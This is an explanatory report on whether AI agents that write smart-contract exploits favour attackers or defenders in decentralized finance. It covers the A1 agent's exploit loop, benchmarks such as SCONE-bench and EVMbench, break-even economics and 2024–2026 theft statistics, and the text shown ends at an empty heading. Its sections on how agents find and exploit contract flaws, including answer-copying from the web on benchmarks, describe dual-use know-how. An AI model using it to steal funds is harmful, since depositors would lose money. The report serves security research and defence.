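# Do AI agents that exploit smart contracts favor attackers over defenders in decentralized finance?

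## How does an AI agent attack a smart contract, and why might attackers gain more?

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves assets according to its own rules. Anyone can write one and put it on the chain, and anyone can then run its functions by sending it a transaction, for example to make a deposit or repay a loan. The Ethereum community's *Introduction to smart contracts* compares it to a vending machine, because the right input guarantees a certain output with no employee in between. Lending, trading and other financial services that run on smart contracts are called decentralized finance, or DeFi. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports that smart contracts manage more than $123.6 billion.

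Bugs in these programs are more dangerous than bugs in most software. The code is public, so an attacker can take time to study it, and it holds the money itself, so a flaw can lead directly to theft. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes as background that losses often happen instantly and cannot be reversed. Developers usually cannot change the code after launch, but Ethereum's guide *Smart contract security* describes some partial remedies. A project can build in an emergency stop, or it can use a "proxy", a contract that forwards every call to a second contract that the project can replace. Both remedies depend on someone with authority acting in time, and upgrades often need several parties to agree. Users also have to trust whoever has that authority.

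DeFi projects pay people to look for flaws in their contracts. An audit is a paid review of a contract's code, usually before launch. According to *DAppSCAN* (2023), auditors typically run automated tools first, then at least two experts read the code by hand, the customer fixes what they find, and the auditors issue a report. An audit of a medium-sized DeFi project costs $70,000 to $150,000 or more. After launch, a bug bounty offers a reward to outsiders who report a flaw. Immunefi, a bounty platform, asks projects that scale their top rewards with the funds at risk to pay at least 10% of those funds. Consensys Diligence's *Why Your Web3 Project Needs A Bug Bounty Program* (2023) gives the example of a flaw that endangers $200 million, for which the reward would be $20 million. It also raises the objection that a hacker could steal the full $200 million instead.

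In July 2025, the computer scientists Arthur Gervais of University College London and Liyi Zhou of the University of Sydney quantified that objection in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*. The paper presented A1, an AI agent that writes working exploits, which are sequences of transactions that use a flaw in a contract to take assets from it. They calculated that, at about $3 an attempt, a thief breaks even when the flaw is worth $6,000, while a bounty hunter needs one worth $60,000. Both list a company, Decentralized Intelligence AG, among their affiliations.

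### Language models as auditors, before agents

Gervais and Zhou had tried language models on this problem two years earlier, with much poorer results. David, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Do you still need a manual smart contract audit?*, took 52 DeFi contracts that attackers had already robbed and asked GPT-4 and an early Claude model a yes-or-no question about each of 38 types of flaw. The contracts had 73 known flaws, so the two models had 146 chances in total to identify one. They succeeded 58 times (40%) but also raised 1,318 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 24 was real. Random guessing would have caught slightly more of the flaws than either model did, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

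Nobody ran anything to test the answers, so a human auditor still had to check whether a "yes" was correct. Trail of Bits' *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023), an audit firm's account of its own experiments, had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier.

### How A1 works

A1 adds execution. It is a scaffold, meaning software that gives a language model tools and runs it in a loop. The user supplies a contract's address and a moment in the blockchain's history. One tool fetches the contract's source code, following any proxy to the code that actually runs. Others recover the settings the contract received at launch, read its state at the chosen moment, and strip out comments and unused code so that the model has less to read. The model then uses this material to guess at a flaw and write a draft exploit.

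The draft then runs on a forked chain, a private copy of the blockchain at that moment, where no real money moves. The last of the six tools converts any tokens the draft gained into the chain's own currency, buys back any that ran short, and checks whether the balance went up. If it did, the run ends. If it didn't, and the model has any of its five tries left, it gets a record of what happened, including the error message for any rejected transaction, and writes another draft.

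One of the simpler test cases shows why the loop helps. In September 2023 a thief attacked sgETH, a token that holders could redeem for ether, Ethereum's currency. The function that transferred ownership of the token contract did not check who was calling it. A1 first tried to get the right to create new tokens directly, but the call failed because the caller lacked the necessary role. On its second try it took ownership first and created the tokens, but could not sell them because no exchange offered a route from sgETH to ether at the time. On its third it redeemed the tokens at the project's own deposit contract and received 2.36 ether, about $3,900. A yes/no auditor might have spotted the open ownership function, but it would not have learned that the tokens could not be sold on an exchange.

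Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt to Pwn*, built a similar loop of drafting, testing and repair, but had much less success on real incidents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced four working exploits for about 38 attacked contracts in their system, whereas it solved 12 of 36 cases inside A1. The comparison is loose because the two sets of cases differ, but it suggests that the tools around a model matter a good deal.

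### What A1 achieved

Gervais and Zhou tested A1 on 36 thefts that took place on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain between April 2021 and April 2025. They used six models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all since overtaken, and ran each model twice per incident. The 432 runs cost $335 in total. Of the 36 incidents, 27 came from VERITE, a benchmark other researchers built to test fuzzers (programs that run code on many generated inputs to find failures). A1 solved 17 of these 27, compared with 10 for ItyFuzz, an established fuzzer.

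The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, solved 23 of the 36 incidents, or 64%, with two runs at each. A single run succeeded 54% of the time. The headline score for o3-pro is higher, at 88.5%, because it leaves out the ten incidents that none of the six models solved. Results also varied a lot by type of flaw. Runs succeeded 40% of the time where a contract failed to check who was calling it, as in the sgETH case, but only 12% of the time where the theft depended on delicately manipulating a trading pool's reserves.

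A1's best exploits earned $9.33 million in simulated revenue, which is the value an agent takes on a forked chain. The 2021 attack on Uranium Finance accounts for $8.59 million, or 92%, of that total, and o3-pro had already learned about this attack in training. When Gervais and Zhou deleted the body of every function and left little more than the contract's name and address, the model still described the exact arithmetic error and how to exploit it. Without Uranium, the total is about $740,000 over 25 incidents, and in five of those the revenue rounds to zero. The agent also started each run with huge reserves, such as 100,000 ether, so it never had to raise capital for an attack.

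Memory does not explain everything, though. Most of the other detections that the pair checked this way disappeared when the code was removed. o3-pro also solved four of the five incidents that happened after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The experiment does not show whether A1 can find unknown flaws, because every contract in the test had a flaw that someone had already exploited, and the user pointed the agent straight at it. In The Register's *At last, a use case for AI agents with sky-high ROI* (2025), Zhou was asked whether A1 had found any new flaws in the wild and replied, "No zero-days for this paper (yet)." A1 also needs source code, so it cannot attack unverified contracts, whose source nobody has published on a blockchain explorer.

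### The break-even calculation

Searching for unknown flaws means scanning many sound contracts for each faulty one, and the economic argument starts there. Let ρ be the incidence rate, the share of scanned contracts that have an exploitable flaw. Let V be the value a thief could take, c the cost of one scan, and b the share of V that a bounty pays. An attacker and a bounty hunter both have A1 and race to scan each contract. Since they have the same tool, Gervais and Zhou give each an even chance of getting there first. The attacker's expected payoff per scan is then

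ρV/2 − c

and the bounty hunter's is

ρbV/2 − c.

The attacker breaks even at V = 2c/ρ and the hunter at V = 2c/(ρb). With c = $3, ρ = 0.1% and b = 10%, the attacker breaks even at $6,000 and the hunter at $60,000.

The ratio of the defender's threshold to the attacker's is 1/b, so the tenfold gap comes entirely from the 10% bounty rule. It would be the same if a scan cost $3,000 or if flaws were a hundred times rarer, and it existed before AI agents did. Cheap agents lower both thresholds, which makes much smaller thefts worth looking for. Gervais and Zhou write that balance would require either bounties close to the full value of the exploit or a tenfold fall in the cost of defence. Cheaper scanning closes the gap only if it gets cheaper for defenders alone. If both sides pay $0.30 per scan, the thresholds drop to $600 and $6,000, and the ratio is still ten.

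Another argument is that attackers can reinvest more in scanning. If 0.1% of contracts are vulnerable, finding one flaw takes about 1,000 scans, which cost $3,000. A $100,000 theft then pays for 33,000 more scans, while a $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for 3,300, so attackers should pull steadily ahead. This holds only if money limits scanning. The bounty hunter still makes an average profit of $2 per scan, compared with the attacker's $47, and can therefore keep scanning. The number of contracts worth scanning is also limited.

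### Who counts as a defender?

The "defender" in this calculation is an outsider working for a reward, whereas the people who run the contract stand to lose V. An owner in the same race would therefore have the same payoff as the attacker, ρV/2 − c, and the same threshold of $6,000. An owner who scans before launch has no competitor, so the factor of ½ drops out and the threshold falls to $3,000, provided that the scan finds the flaw and that the flaw would otherwise have led to a theft.

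| Who scans | Expected payoff per scan | Break-even value of V |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, in a race | ρV/2 − c | $6,000 |
| Bounty hunter, in a race | ρbV/2 − c | $60,000 |
| Owner, in a race | ρV/2 − c | $6,000 |
| Owner, before launch | ρV − c | $3,000 |

Zhou draws the same conclusion, telling The Register that project teams and attackers both have the contract's entire value at stake, so teams should scan their own code continuously rather than wait for third parties. This seems right, with two reservations. Most of the money in a DeFi contract belongs to depositors, and a team that would not bear their losses may not act as though the money were its own. Also, a scan before launch uses the models available then, and an attacker can return to the unchanged code a year later with a better one.

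The flat 10% bounty is a simplification. The programme in Immunefi's *Immutable* (2025), run for a gaming company, pays 10% of the funds affected by a critical flaw, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $1 million. A flaw that endangers $60,000 therefore earns $50,000, or 83%. At an incidence of 0.1%, the hunter would net $22 a scan and the attacker $27. A minimum like this one nearly closes the gap in the range where the calculation has attackers making a profit and hunters making a loss. The maximum lowers the percentage for large flaws, so one that endangers $100 million earns 1%. Scanning at that scale is very profitable for both sides, and the concern is whether the finder will report the flaw or exploit it. If a contract has no bounty, an honest finder earns nothing.

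### What the calculation leaves out

The $3 estimate is probably too low. Gervais and Zhou call it the 95th percentile of o3-pro's costs, yet the average o3-pro run in their own data cost $3.59. That average includes runs that stopped early because they had succeeded. In a real search, nearly every contract has no exploitable flaw, so nearly every run would use all five tries and cost about $5.16. At that cost, the thresholds become roughly $10,000 and $103,000. *CyberChainBench* (2026) reports costs for other agents from $0.37 to $14.92 per case, depending on the model. The 0.1% is also an assumption, but a plausible one, since the AI company Anthropic scanned 2,849 recent contracts in October 2025 and its agents found exploitable flaws in two, or 0.07%.

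The race calculation also assumes that the agent always succeeds, but o3-pro failed nearly half the time on contracts with known flaws. Suppose each side has a 54% chance of finding a given flaw. If their failures are independent, the attacker wins 40% of the races and needs about $7,600 to break even. If they always fail on the same contracts, which may be more realistic when both use identical tools, the attacker needs about $11,000. The hunter needs ten times as much in either case. For an owner who scans once before launch, the break-even amount rises from $3,000 to about $5,500.

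Defending a smart contract takes more human labour than attacking one. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a cost model of AI-assisted defence, counts the hours that people spend confirming a finding, judging its severity, sorting reports and preparing a repair. A thief can skip most of that work. Gervais and Zhou acknowledge that they leave out human triage, though A1 does save much of the confirming because it reports only exploits that made money on a forked chain. The owner must still repair the flaw, and the cost of the repair adds to the owner's threshold dollar for dollar. If the repair took twenty hours at $150 an hour, the pre-launch threshold would double to $6,000.

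Comparing the bounty with the loot leaves out the attacker's legal risk. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), an economic model of honest and criminal hackers racing for the same bugs, subtracts the risk of getting caught from the criminal's gain. In this model, each side's chance of winning depends on effort instead of being fixed at one half, so a higher bounty draws more honest effort and lowers the criminals' odds. Legal risk alone is unlikely to make the two sides' gains equal. If the bounty is 10% of the loot, legal risk would have to offset the other 90%, and The Register cites an estimated enforcement rate for cybercrime of 0.05%.

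### What a week's delay costs

Gervais and Zhou report in their abstract that A1 has an 86–89% probability of success if it starts at once and 6–21% if it starts a week late. To estimate these probabilities, they measured how long each flaw had been on the chain before the historical theft, which they could do for 19 of the 36 incidents. For each model, they then randomly paired a flaw's lifetime with an A1 running time 100,000 times and counted how often A1 would have finished before the theft.

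The 86–89% range is the chance of finishing in time, whether or not the run finds anything. The 6–21% range is that chance multiplied by the model's success rate, so the two aren't directly comparable. The table with the lower figures also has a column for no delay, where o3-pro's figure is 46.5% (85.9% times its 54.2% success rate). A week's delay therefore lowers o3-pro's chance of success from 46.5% to 21%, or from 86% to about 39% on timing alone. That is a drop of somewhat more than half, whereas the abstract suggests a fall from near-certainty to one in five at best.

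Gervais and Zhou write that half of the flaws survived for more than 24 days. This looks like a slip for 24 hours, because in the same arithmetic a delay of a single day already cuts the timing figure to 50%.

It also undercuts their claim, which Zhou repeated to The Register, that o3-pro stays profitable at an incidence of 0.1% even when it starts 30 days late. Their estimate caps revenue at $20,000 per exploit. After one week, the expected revenue per scan is $4.20 (0.1% × $20,000 × 21%), but the cost is at least $6, including their $3 for overhead. The caption of their chart gives the incidence needed as 0.6%.

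All of these lifetimes come from thefts before mid-2025, and Gervais and Zhou assume in this analysis that only defenders have A1. They write that attackers would behave differently if they had it too, and the historical data would no longer apply. An owner who could once count on about a day between launch and theft might then have much less time.

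## How well do AI agents find, exploit and repair flaws in tests?

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a much larger test than the one Gervais and Zhou gave A1. Anthropic ran the project with MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The benchmark contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains. For each contract, an agent gets the source code, a forked copy of the chain, an hour and a million units of the chain's own currency. It passes if it increases that balance by at least 0.1 units.

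Ten models together solved 207 of the 405 cases (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated revenue. Each model had eight tries per case and needed only one success. Since the models may have read about the older thefts, the team also scored 34 cases from after the knowledge cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together solved 19 of them, for $4.6 million. Two contracts account for 92% of that money. On one of them, FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it also attacked other pools of money that the same flaw exposed.

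*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a May rerun of the benchmark on 12 newer cases from after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, exploited all 12 and took $35 million, again with eight tries per case. The next-best model took about $20 million.

Both publications estimate how quickly simulated revenue doubles: every 1.3 months in the first, and every 0.7 months in the second for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. Both estimates depend on very few contracts. Leaving out the two most lucrative of the original 34 cuts revenue from $4.6 million to about $370,000. Revenue a year earlier was $5,000, so if none of that came from those two contracts, leaving them out raises the doubling time from about 1.2 months to 1.9. The newer estimate uses only 12 contracts, and much of Mythos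 Preview's lead comes from Truebit, which only one other model could exploit, and Makina, which no other model could.

Xiao and colleagues also found that the revenue from an exploit depends mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on how complex the attack was. One extra success on a rich contract can therefore look like a large gain in ability. The share of cases solved is a steadier measure, and on cases after the cutoffs it rose from 2% to 56% in a year. Mythos Preview solved all 12 cases in the newer set, so the share solved can't be used to measure further progress on that set.

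### A search for unknown flaws

Like the A1 test, SCONE-bench covers only known flaws, so it doesn't measure what a real search would cost. To find out, the same team at Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on 2,849 recent contracts in simulation in October 2025. The two flaws that both agents found were worth $3,694 together. GPT-5's fees came to $3,476, or $1.22 a contract, which leaves a profit of $218.

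That profit depends on having no competition. In the even race that Gervais and Zhou describe, the expected revenue would halve to $1,847 and the scan would lose money. A bounty hunter paid 10% of the full revenue would have earned $369 at most. Xiao and colleagues expect searches to get cheaper, partly because the fee depends largely on how much text a model processes, and the median amount processed to produce a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude.

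The first flaw was in a function that estimated a holder's rewards. The developers had forgotten to make it read-only, so each call credited the caller with extra tokens. The developers did not answer the researchers' messages. While the researchers arranged a rescue with SEAL, a group that responds to crypto security emergencies, an anonymous well-meaning hacker recovered the money and returned it to its owners. The second flaw let anyone collect certain fees if a token's creator had not named a recipient. The researchers found no way to contact that developer, and four days after the agent's discovery a real attacker used the flaw to take about $1,000.

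Xiao and colleagues conclude that developers should adopt AI for defence now. They argue that an agent that can exploit a flaw can also help repair it, and that teams can run the benchmark's agent on their own contracts before launch. They published the benchmark because attackers already have a strong financial motive to build such tools. The scan supports the advice to test before launch, since the first contract had nearly $19,000 at risk at its peak and its owner could have found the flaw beforehand for about $1.22. The claim about repair needs other evidence, because SCONE-bench tests only exploitation.

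### Tests of detection and repair

EVMbench, which OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests agents on all three tasks. Most of its flaws come from public contests in which auditors compete to find bugs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), an agent in "detect" mode reviews a project's code and is scored on the share of the auditors' listed flaws that it reports. In "patch" mode, it edits the code, and automated tests check that the exploit no longer works and that the contract still works as intended. In "exploit" mode, it attacks contracts on a private test blockchain, and a program replays its transactions to determine what the agent took.

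OpenAI's revised figures for EVMbench, which now covers 117 flaws, give its own GPT-5.3-Codex an exploit score of 71.0%. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. At launch, the benchmark covered 120 flaws and GPT-5.3-Codex's exploit score was 72.2%. *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, a post by the audit firm Cantina, lists the best launch scores for the other two tests as 45.6% for detection, by Claude Opus 4.6, and 41.5% for patching, by GPT-5.3-Codex. Only 24 of the 120 flaws were in the exploit test and 45 in the patch test.

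OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stopped after reporting one problem in detect mode but kept going in exploit mode, where they had a clear goal. It described the benchmark as a "call to action" for developers to add AI to their audits, and committed $10 million in credits for its models to cyber defence. In *EVMbench*, written for Paradigm, Yukseloglu (2026) said that the best models exploited fewer than 20% of the critical bugs when the project began, and predicted that agents would do a growing share of audits.

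The benchmark's answer key contains mistakes. OpenZeppelin (2026), an audit firm developing its own AI security tools, reviewed part of the key and judged at least four high-severity flaws invalid because the attacks they describe do not work. According to one entry, a trader can cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but the second cancellation fails because the first erases the order's owner. An agent that correctly ignored these four of the 120 flaws would lose 3.3 points in detect mode.

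Detection scores have risen since the launch. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, repeated the detect test with models available at the end of May 2026. GPT-5.5 found 79 of the 120 flaws (66%), and 97 (81%) when it could consult a library of written audit guidance. Claude Opus 4.8 found 62 without the library and 64 with it, but it never opened the guidance, so the difference is probably due to chance. GPT-5.5 also reported 195 findings that matched none of the 120 flaws. Some may be real flaws that the auditors missed, but a person would have to check them all.

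### Why do the results conflict?

Other tests have given very different results. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, by researchers at Zhejiang University and the security firm BlockSec, tested agents on 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, too recent for any of the models to have learned about. The best agent, Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 (65%) of the 20 cases the researchers could grade. Five agents each tried to exploit all 22 contracts, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

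*CyberChainBench* (June 2026) tested AI agents on 541 past thefts. Its best agent, which used GPT-5.5, scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching. *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* (April 2026), from the venture capital firm a16z crypto, tested a GPT-5.4 agent on 20 cases of price manipulation, in which an attacker distorts a price that a contract relies on. The agent exploited two (10%) unaided and 14 (70%) with guidance based on the same 20 thefts. An earlier score was higher because the agent had access to later data.

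| Test | Best detection | Best exploitation | Best repair | Conditions for exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, cases after June 2025 | not tested | 65% | not tested | Eight tries |
| EVMbench | 45.6% at launch | 71.0% | 41.5% at launch | Selected contest flaws |
| BlockSec and Zhejiang's 22 thefts | 65% | 0% | not tested | One try, no hints |
| a16z crypto, unaided | not scored | 10% | not tested | Price manipulation only |
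| SCONE-bench, 2026 cases | not tested | 100% | not tested | Eight tries |
| CyberChainBench | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% | Agent knows the flaw's type and function |

Newer models explain only some of the differences. BlockSec and Zhejiang ran their tests in late February and early March 2026, before the release of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's outside review, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, found that model to be a major advance in building exploits. However, model age cannot explain why Opus 4.5 solved 13 of 20 fresh cases on SCONE-bench while its successor, Opus 4.6, solved none of BlockSec and Zhejiang's 22.

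The number of tries also affects scores. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each independent try will succeed at least once in eight tries 57% of the time. This could make a weak agent look strong on SCONE-bench, but it cannot explain a score of zero in 110 attempts, since a 10% success rate should produce about 11 successes. Single runs are also noisy. BlockSec and Zhejiang ran GPT-5.3-Codex on EVMbench's exploit tasks at four levels of reasoning effort. It scored between 41% and 50%, with its best result at medium effort, well below the 71.0% OpenAI reported.

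The help that agents receive probably makes a larger difference than the scaffold, which alone moved detection scores by at most five points in BlockSec and Zhejiang's comparisons. For exploitation, SCONE-bench gives agents a huge starting balance and a tool that finds the best way to sell tokens. CyberChainBench gives them the type of flaw, the function that contains it and the profit from each draft exploit. BlockSec and Zhejiang's agents had up to six hours per case but no hints, and they had to prepare the tokens for the attack themselves. They often gave up after repeated failures.

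Even so, the zero success rate for exploits is hard to reconcile with the results of the other tests. In six of the 22 cases, the flaw was simple enough for all or nearly all agents to identify, but no agent's exploit worked. The failures may be due as much to the test setup as to the agents.

Price manipulation is harder to exploit than some other types of flaw because it usually takes several coordinated steps in the right amounts. A1 had also done poorly on thefts of this kind. The a16z crypto agent correctly identified the flaw in every case it failed to exploit, but it sometimes missed a step or abandoned a correct plan because it underestimated the profit. Its 70% score with guidance is close to an upper limit for that agent, since the guidance came from the answers.

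Models can score higher on flaws that were described in their training data. About 36 of EVMbench's 40 audits date from before August 2025, so the published reports could be in many of the models' training data. On CyberChainBench, Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% on thefts before 2025 to 20.9% on later ones, while its exploit score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. Training on reports of a theft seems to help a model identify the flaw more than it helps it write a working attack.

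An agent with internet access can also look up the answer. In *Beyond Copying*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the contracts in 203 public cases so that the original attack failed but the flaw remained. In a sample of these cases, agents solved 23.2% of the unchanged tasks and 13.9% of the changed ones by copying answers they found online. But the agents adapted well to the changes. Four of the six models exploited more contracts after the changes than before, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

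Some of the most recent scores on smart contracts come from the same experiment, in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from September 2026, exploited 65% of the contracts at an average cost of $0.21 each. No SCONE-bench score appears to be public for any model later than Mythos Preview, but newer models have kept improving on other security tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (December 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. These tests do not measure skill with smart contracts, but the results make it likely that the 0% and 10% scores from the spring are out of date.

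### Do higher exploit scores mean that attackers have the advantage?

The best agents score higher on exploiting than on patching in both EVMbench and CyberChainBench. This gap may not mean that attackers have an advantage, because exploiting and patching are tested on different cases and scored by different rules. EVMbench gives partial credit to an exploit that takes only some of the money. CyberChainBench scores an exploit by its profit as a share of the real thief's profit, so half the profit earns half a point. A patch earns a point only if it blocks the original attack and still allows legitimate transactions from the past to go through.

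GPT-5.5's patches blocked the attack in 47.9% of CyberChainBench's cases, but about half of them also broke normal use. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of attacks but scored only 1.1%, because nearly all its patches also shut out ordinary users. Such patches are useless as permanent repairs. In an emergency, though, an owner might want to block everyone for a few hours while someone writes a proper fix, and the score doesn't reflect that use.

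The gap disappears when the tasks are more alike. When EVMbench's developers gave GPT-5.2 hints about which mechanism was faulty, it patched 90.2% of the flaws in the patch test and exploited 76.4% of those in the exploit test, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. Peng and colleagues tested six models on the same contracts for both tasks. Four did better at patching, and on average the six patched 46% and exploited 44%.

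The hints helped so much with patching that finding the flaw seems to be the hardest part of a repair. Attackers have an advantage at this step that average scores don't show, because an attacker may need only one flaw that its agent can exploit, while the owner needs to find them all. EVMbench lists three flaws per audit on average. If an agent has a 66% chance of finding each one, as GPT-5.5 did, and the chances are independent, it will find at least one of three flaws 96% of the time but all three only 29% of the time. The owner can go first, though, and fix every flaw the agent finds. An attacker with the same agent will then succeed only if a later run finds a flaw that earlier runs missed.

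## Are AI agents already behind thefts from DeFi?

Nobody appears to have publicly proved that an AI agent carried out any of the large DeFi thefts in 2026. But attacks on smart contracts became much more common in the same months that agents became good at exploiting these contracts, which is indirect evidence that agents were involved. The increase is easy to miss in yearly loss totals because most of the stolen money goes to thieves who deceive employees or take over a company's systems, without exploiting a flaw in a contract.

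### What do the loss totals count?

Companies that track crypto thefts report different totals. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, counted $3.38 billion stolen in 2024 and $3.41 billion in 2025 up to early December, according to a news summary by TodayOnChain. Immunefi's *What an Onchain Hack Actually Costs* reports $1.27 billion in 2024 and $3.4 billion in 2025. Thefts from individuals' wallets probably explain much of the 2024 gap, since they made up 44% of Chainalysis's total that year, while Immunefi counts publicly known attacks on projects. Counts of attacks also differ. Immunefi found 94 in 2024 and 97 in 2025, while the security firm SlowMist counted 410 and 200, according to Unlock Blockchain.

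Thieves took $972 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026). The security firm Blockaid put the half-year total at about $1.1 billion. On 29 October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. That theft raised losses to about $6.5 billion for October and a record $9.2 billion for the year, according to figures from the security firm CertiK reported by Taiwan's 品傳媒 in *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026). Excluding money that was frozen or returned, CertiK puts October's losses at $3.47 billion.

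Losses fell back to about $268 million in November. Eleven wallet breaches made up $207.6 million of that, according to Rivas's *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (2026). CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports that the security firm PeckShield counted 64 large attacks that month and that the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa lost the most, about $133 million.

| Period | Who counted | Amount stolen | Attacks |
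|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Chainalysis | $3.38 billion | not given |
| 2024 | Immunefi | $1.27 billion | 94 |
| 2024 | SlowMist | $2.01 billion | 410 |
| 2025 | Chainalysis | $3.41 billion | not given |
| 2025 | Immunefi | $3.4 billion | 97 |
| 2025 | SlowMist | $2.94 billion | 200 |
| January to June 2026 | TRM Labs | $972 million | 207 |
| January to June 2026 | Blockaid | $1.1 billion | 212 |
| October 2026 | CertiK | $6.5 billion | not given |
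| November 2026 | CertiK | $268 million | not given |
| November 2026 | PeckShield | $269 million | 64 |

A single theft accounts for 44% of Immunefi's total for 2025. In February of that year, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange that holds its customers' crypto, by tricking its staff into approving a transfer. The theft didn't depend on a flaw in a DeFi contract, so it has no bearing on whether agents like A1 are behind DeFi thefts.

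The November 2025 theft from Balancer, a DeFi exchange, is a better example of what such an agent might do. Balancer's contracts made small rounding errors, and the attacker used long chains of trades to magnify them until the pools were empty. The same code ran on six blockchains, and several audits had missed the flaw, according to Blockport's *DeFi hacks dip but one bug drained $128M on six chains*. Trail of Bits puts the loss at $100 million.

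Losses from DeFi alone have moved differently from the totals. They fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $534 million in 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *DeFi’s old hack vectors are fading*, and rose to $680 million in 2025, according to DeepStrike, which cites Immunefi. Without Balancer's $128 million, the 2025 figure would be $552 million, only 3% more than in 2024. About 89% of the 2025 losses came from flaws in the contracts' logic. So up to the end of 2025, contract exploits were costing DeFi about as much as before, even if attackers had help from AI.

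### More attacks, mostly small

TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm, counted 207 attacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 in the first half of 2025. It attributes much of the increase to smart contract exploits, which made up 125 of the 207. The median loss was about $219,000, and the mean was $4.7 million.

Stolen keys and compromised systems accounted for about 15% of the attacks but 76% of the money stolen. All other attacks accounted for about $233 million, including a $24 million robbery in which the thieves used physical force. The 125 contract exploits therefore accounted for at most about $210 million, or an average of at most $1.7 million each.

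Other counts also point to a real increase. DefiLlama, a site that tracks money in DeFi, listed about 70 exploits and $746 million in losses between April and mid-June, roughly twice the previous record for a quarter, according to The Defiant's *Q2 2026 Sets All-Time High for DeFi Hack Count* (2026). Unchained reports that Blockaid attributes 74% of the money stolen in the half-year to compromised credentials and systems, close to TRM's share. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) gives Immunefi's figures for the same six months as 207 attacks and $972 million. These match TRM's exactly, so they probably do not come from a separate count.

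One would expect this pattern if cheap agents had made small thefts worth looking for, as Gervais and Zhou's calculation implies. But the median loss in DeFi was already falling, from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025, and much of that period came before agents could write working exploits. The number of attacks jumped more recently, which fits the timing of better agents more closely.

### Did AI help with the April thefts?

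DeFi lost $621 million in April 2026, according to Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, whom Traders Union cites. Two thefts account for about $577 million of it. On 1 April, thieves took $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. They had prepared for weeks, using transactions signed in advance for later use, and they took over the powers of the council that administers the exchange. Drift said the thieves had not exploited any flaw in its programs or smart contracts (The Hacker News, 2026).

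KelpDAO lost $292 million on 18 April through its bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. The bridge relied on a single outside verifier to confirm transfers. After someone compromised that verifier, it approved a malicious transfer, according to Blockaid's analysis in The Defiant.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM and a former FBI analyst, thought it highly likely that the attackers had used AI to select their targets and design the exploits. Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) also cites TRM as saying that they appear to have used AI. TRM was more cautious in its own publication, *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), which says that TRM's analysts "have begun to speculate" that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people.

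Carlsen inferred from the thefts' sophistication that the thieves had used AI. This is weak evidence, because Bybit's thieves carried out an elaborate deception more than a year earlier and stole five times as much money. Cointelegraph found that nobody had conclusively linked any of April's attacks to flaws that AI had found. Even if Carlsen is right, AI that helps thieves choose a victim and win an employee's trust is a different threat from an agent that searches contracts for flaws, and auditing the code would not stop it.

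### What would prove that an attacker used AI?

The blockchain shows what a transaction did but not how someone came up with it. Stronger evidence would have to come from the attacker's side, such as a seized computer, a server that investigators inspected, or an AI company's records of what a customer asked its model to do. The AI company would have no such records if the attacker ran an open-weight model on private hardware.

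Investigators do have some evidence of this kind for North Korea. In August 2026, the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had run language models on its own servers. cyberwarrior76 (2026), in *THE OFFLINE TURN*, judges the finding credible but notes that Genians is its only source. The finding shows that a North Korean group has the tools but does not link those tools to a theft from DeFi.

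AI also played a documented part in the Binance theft, but Binance's account does not say that an AI agent planned the theft or wrote any part of it. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the campaign began in June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. The hackers also staged fake job interviews and compromised AI tools that Binance used internally. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, adds that the hackers never stole Binance's keys, because Binance's own systems signed every transaction they wrote.

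### Attacks on old and unpublished code

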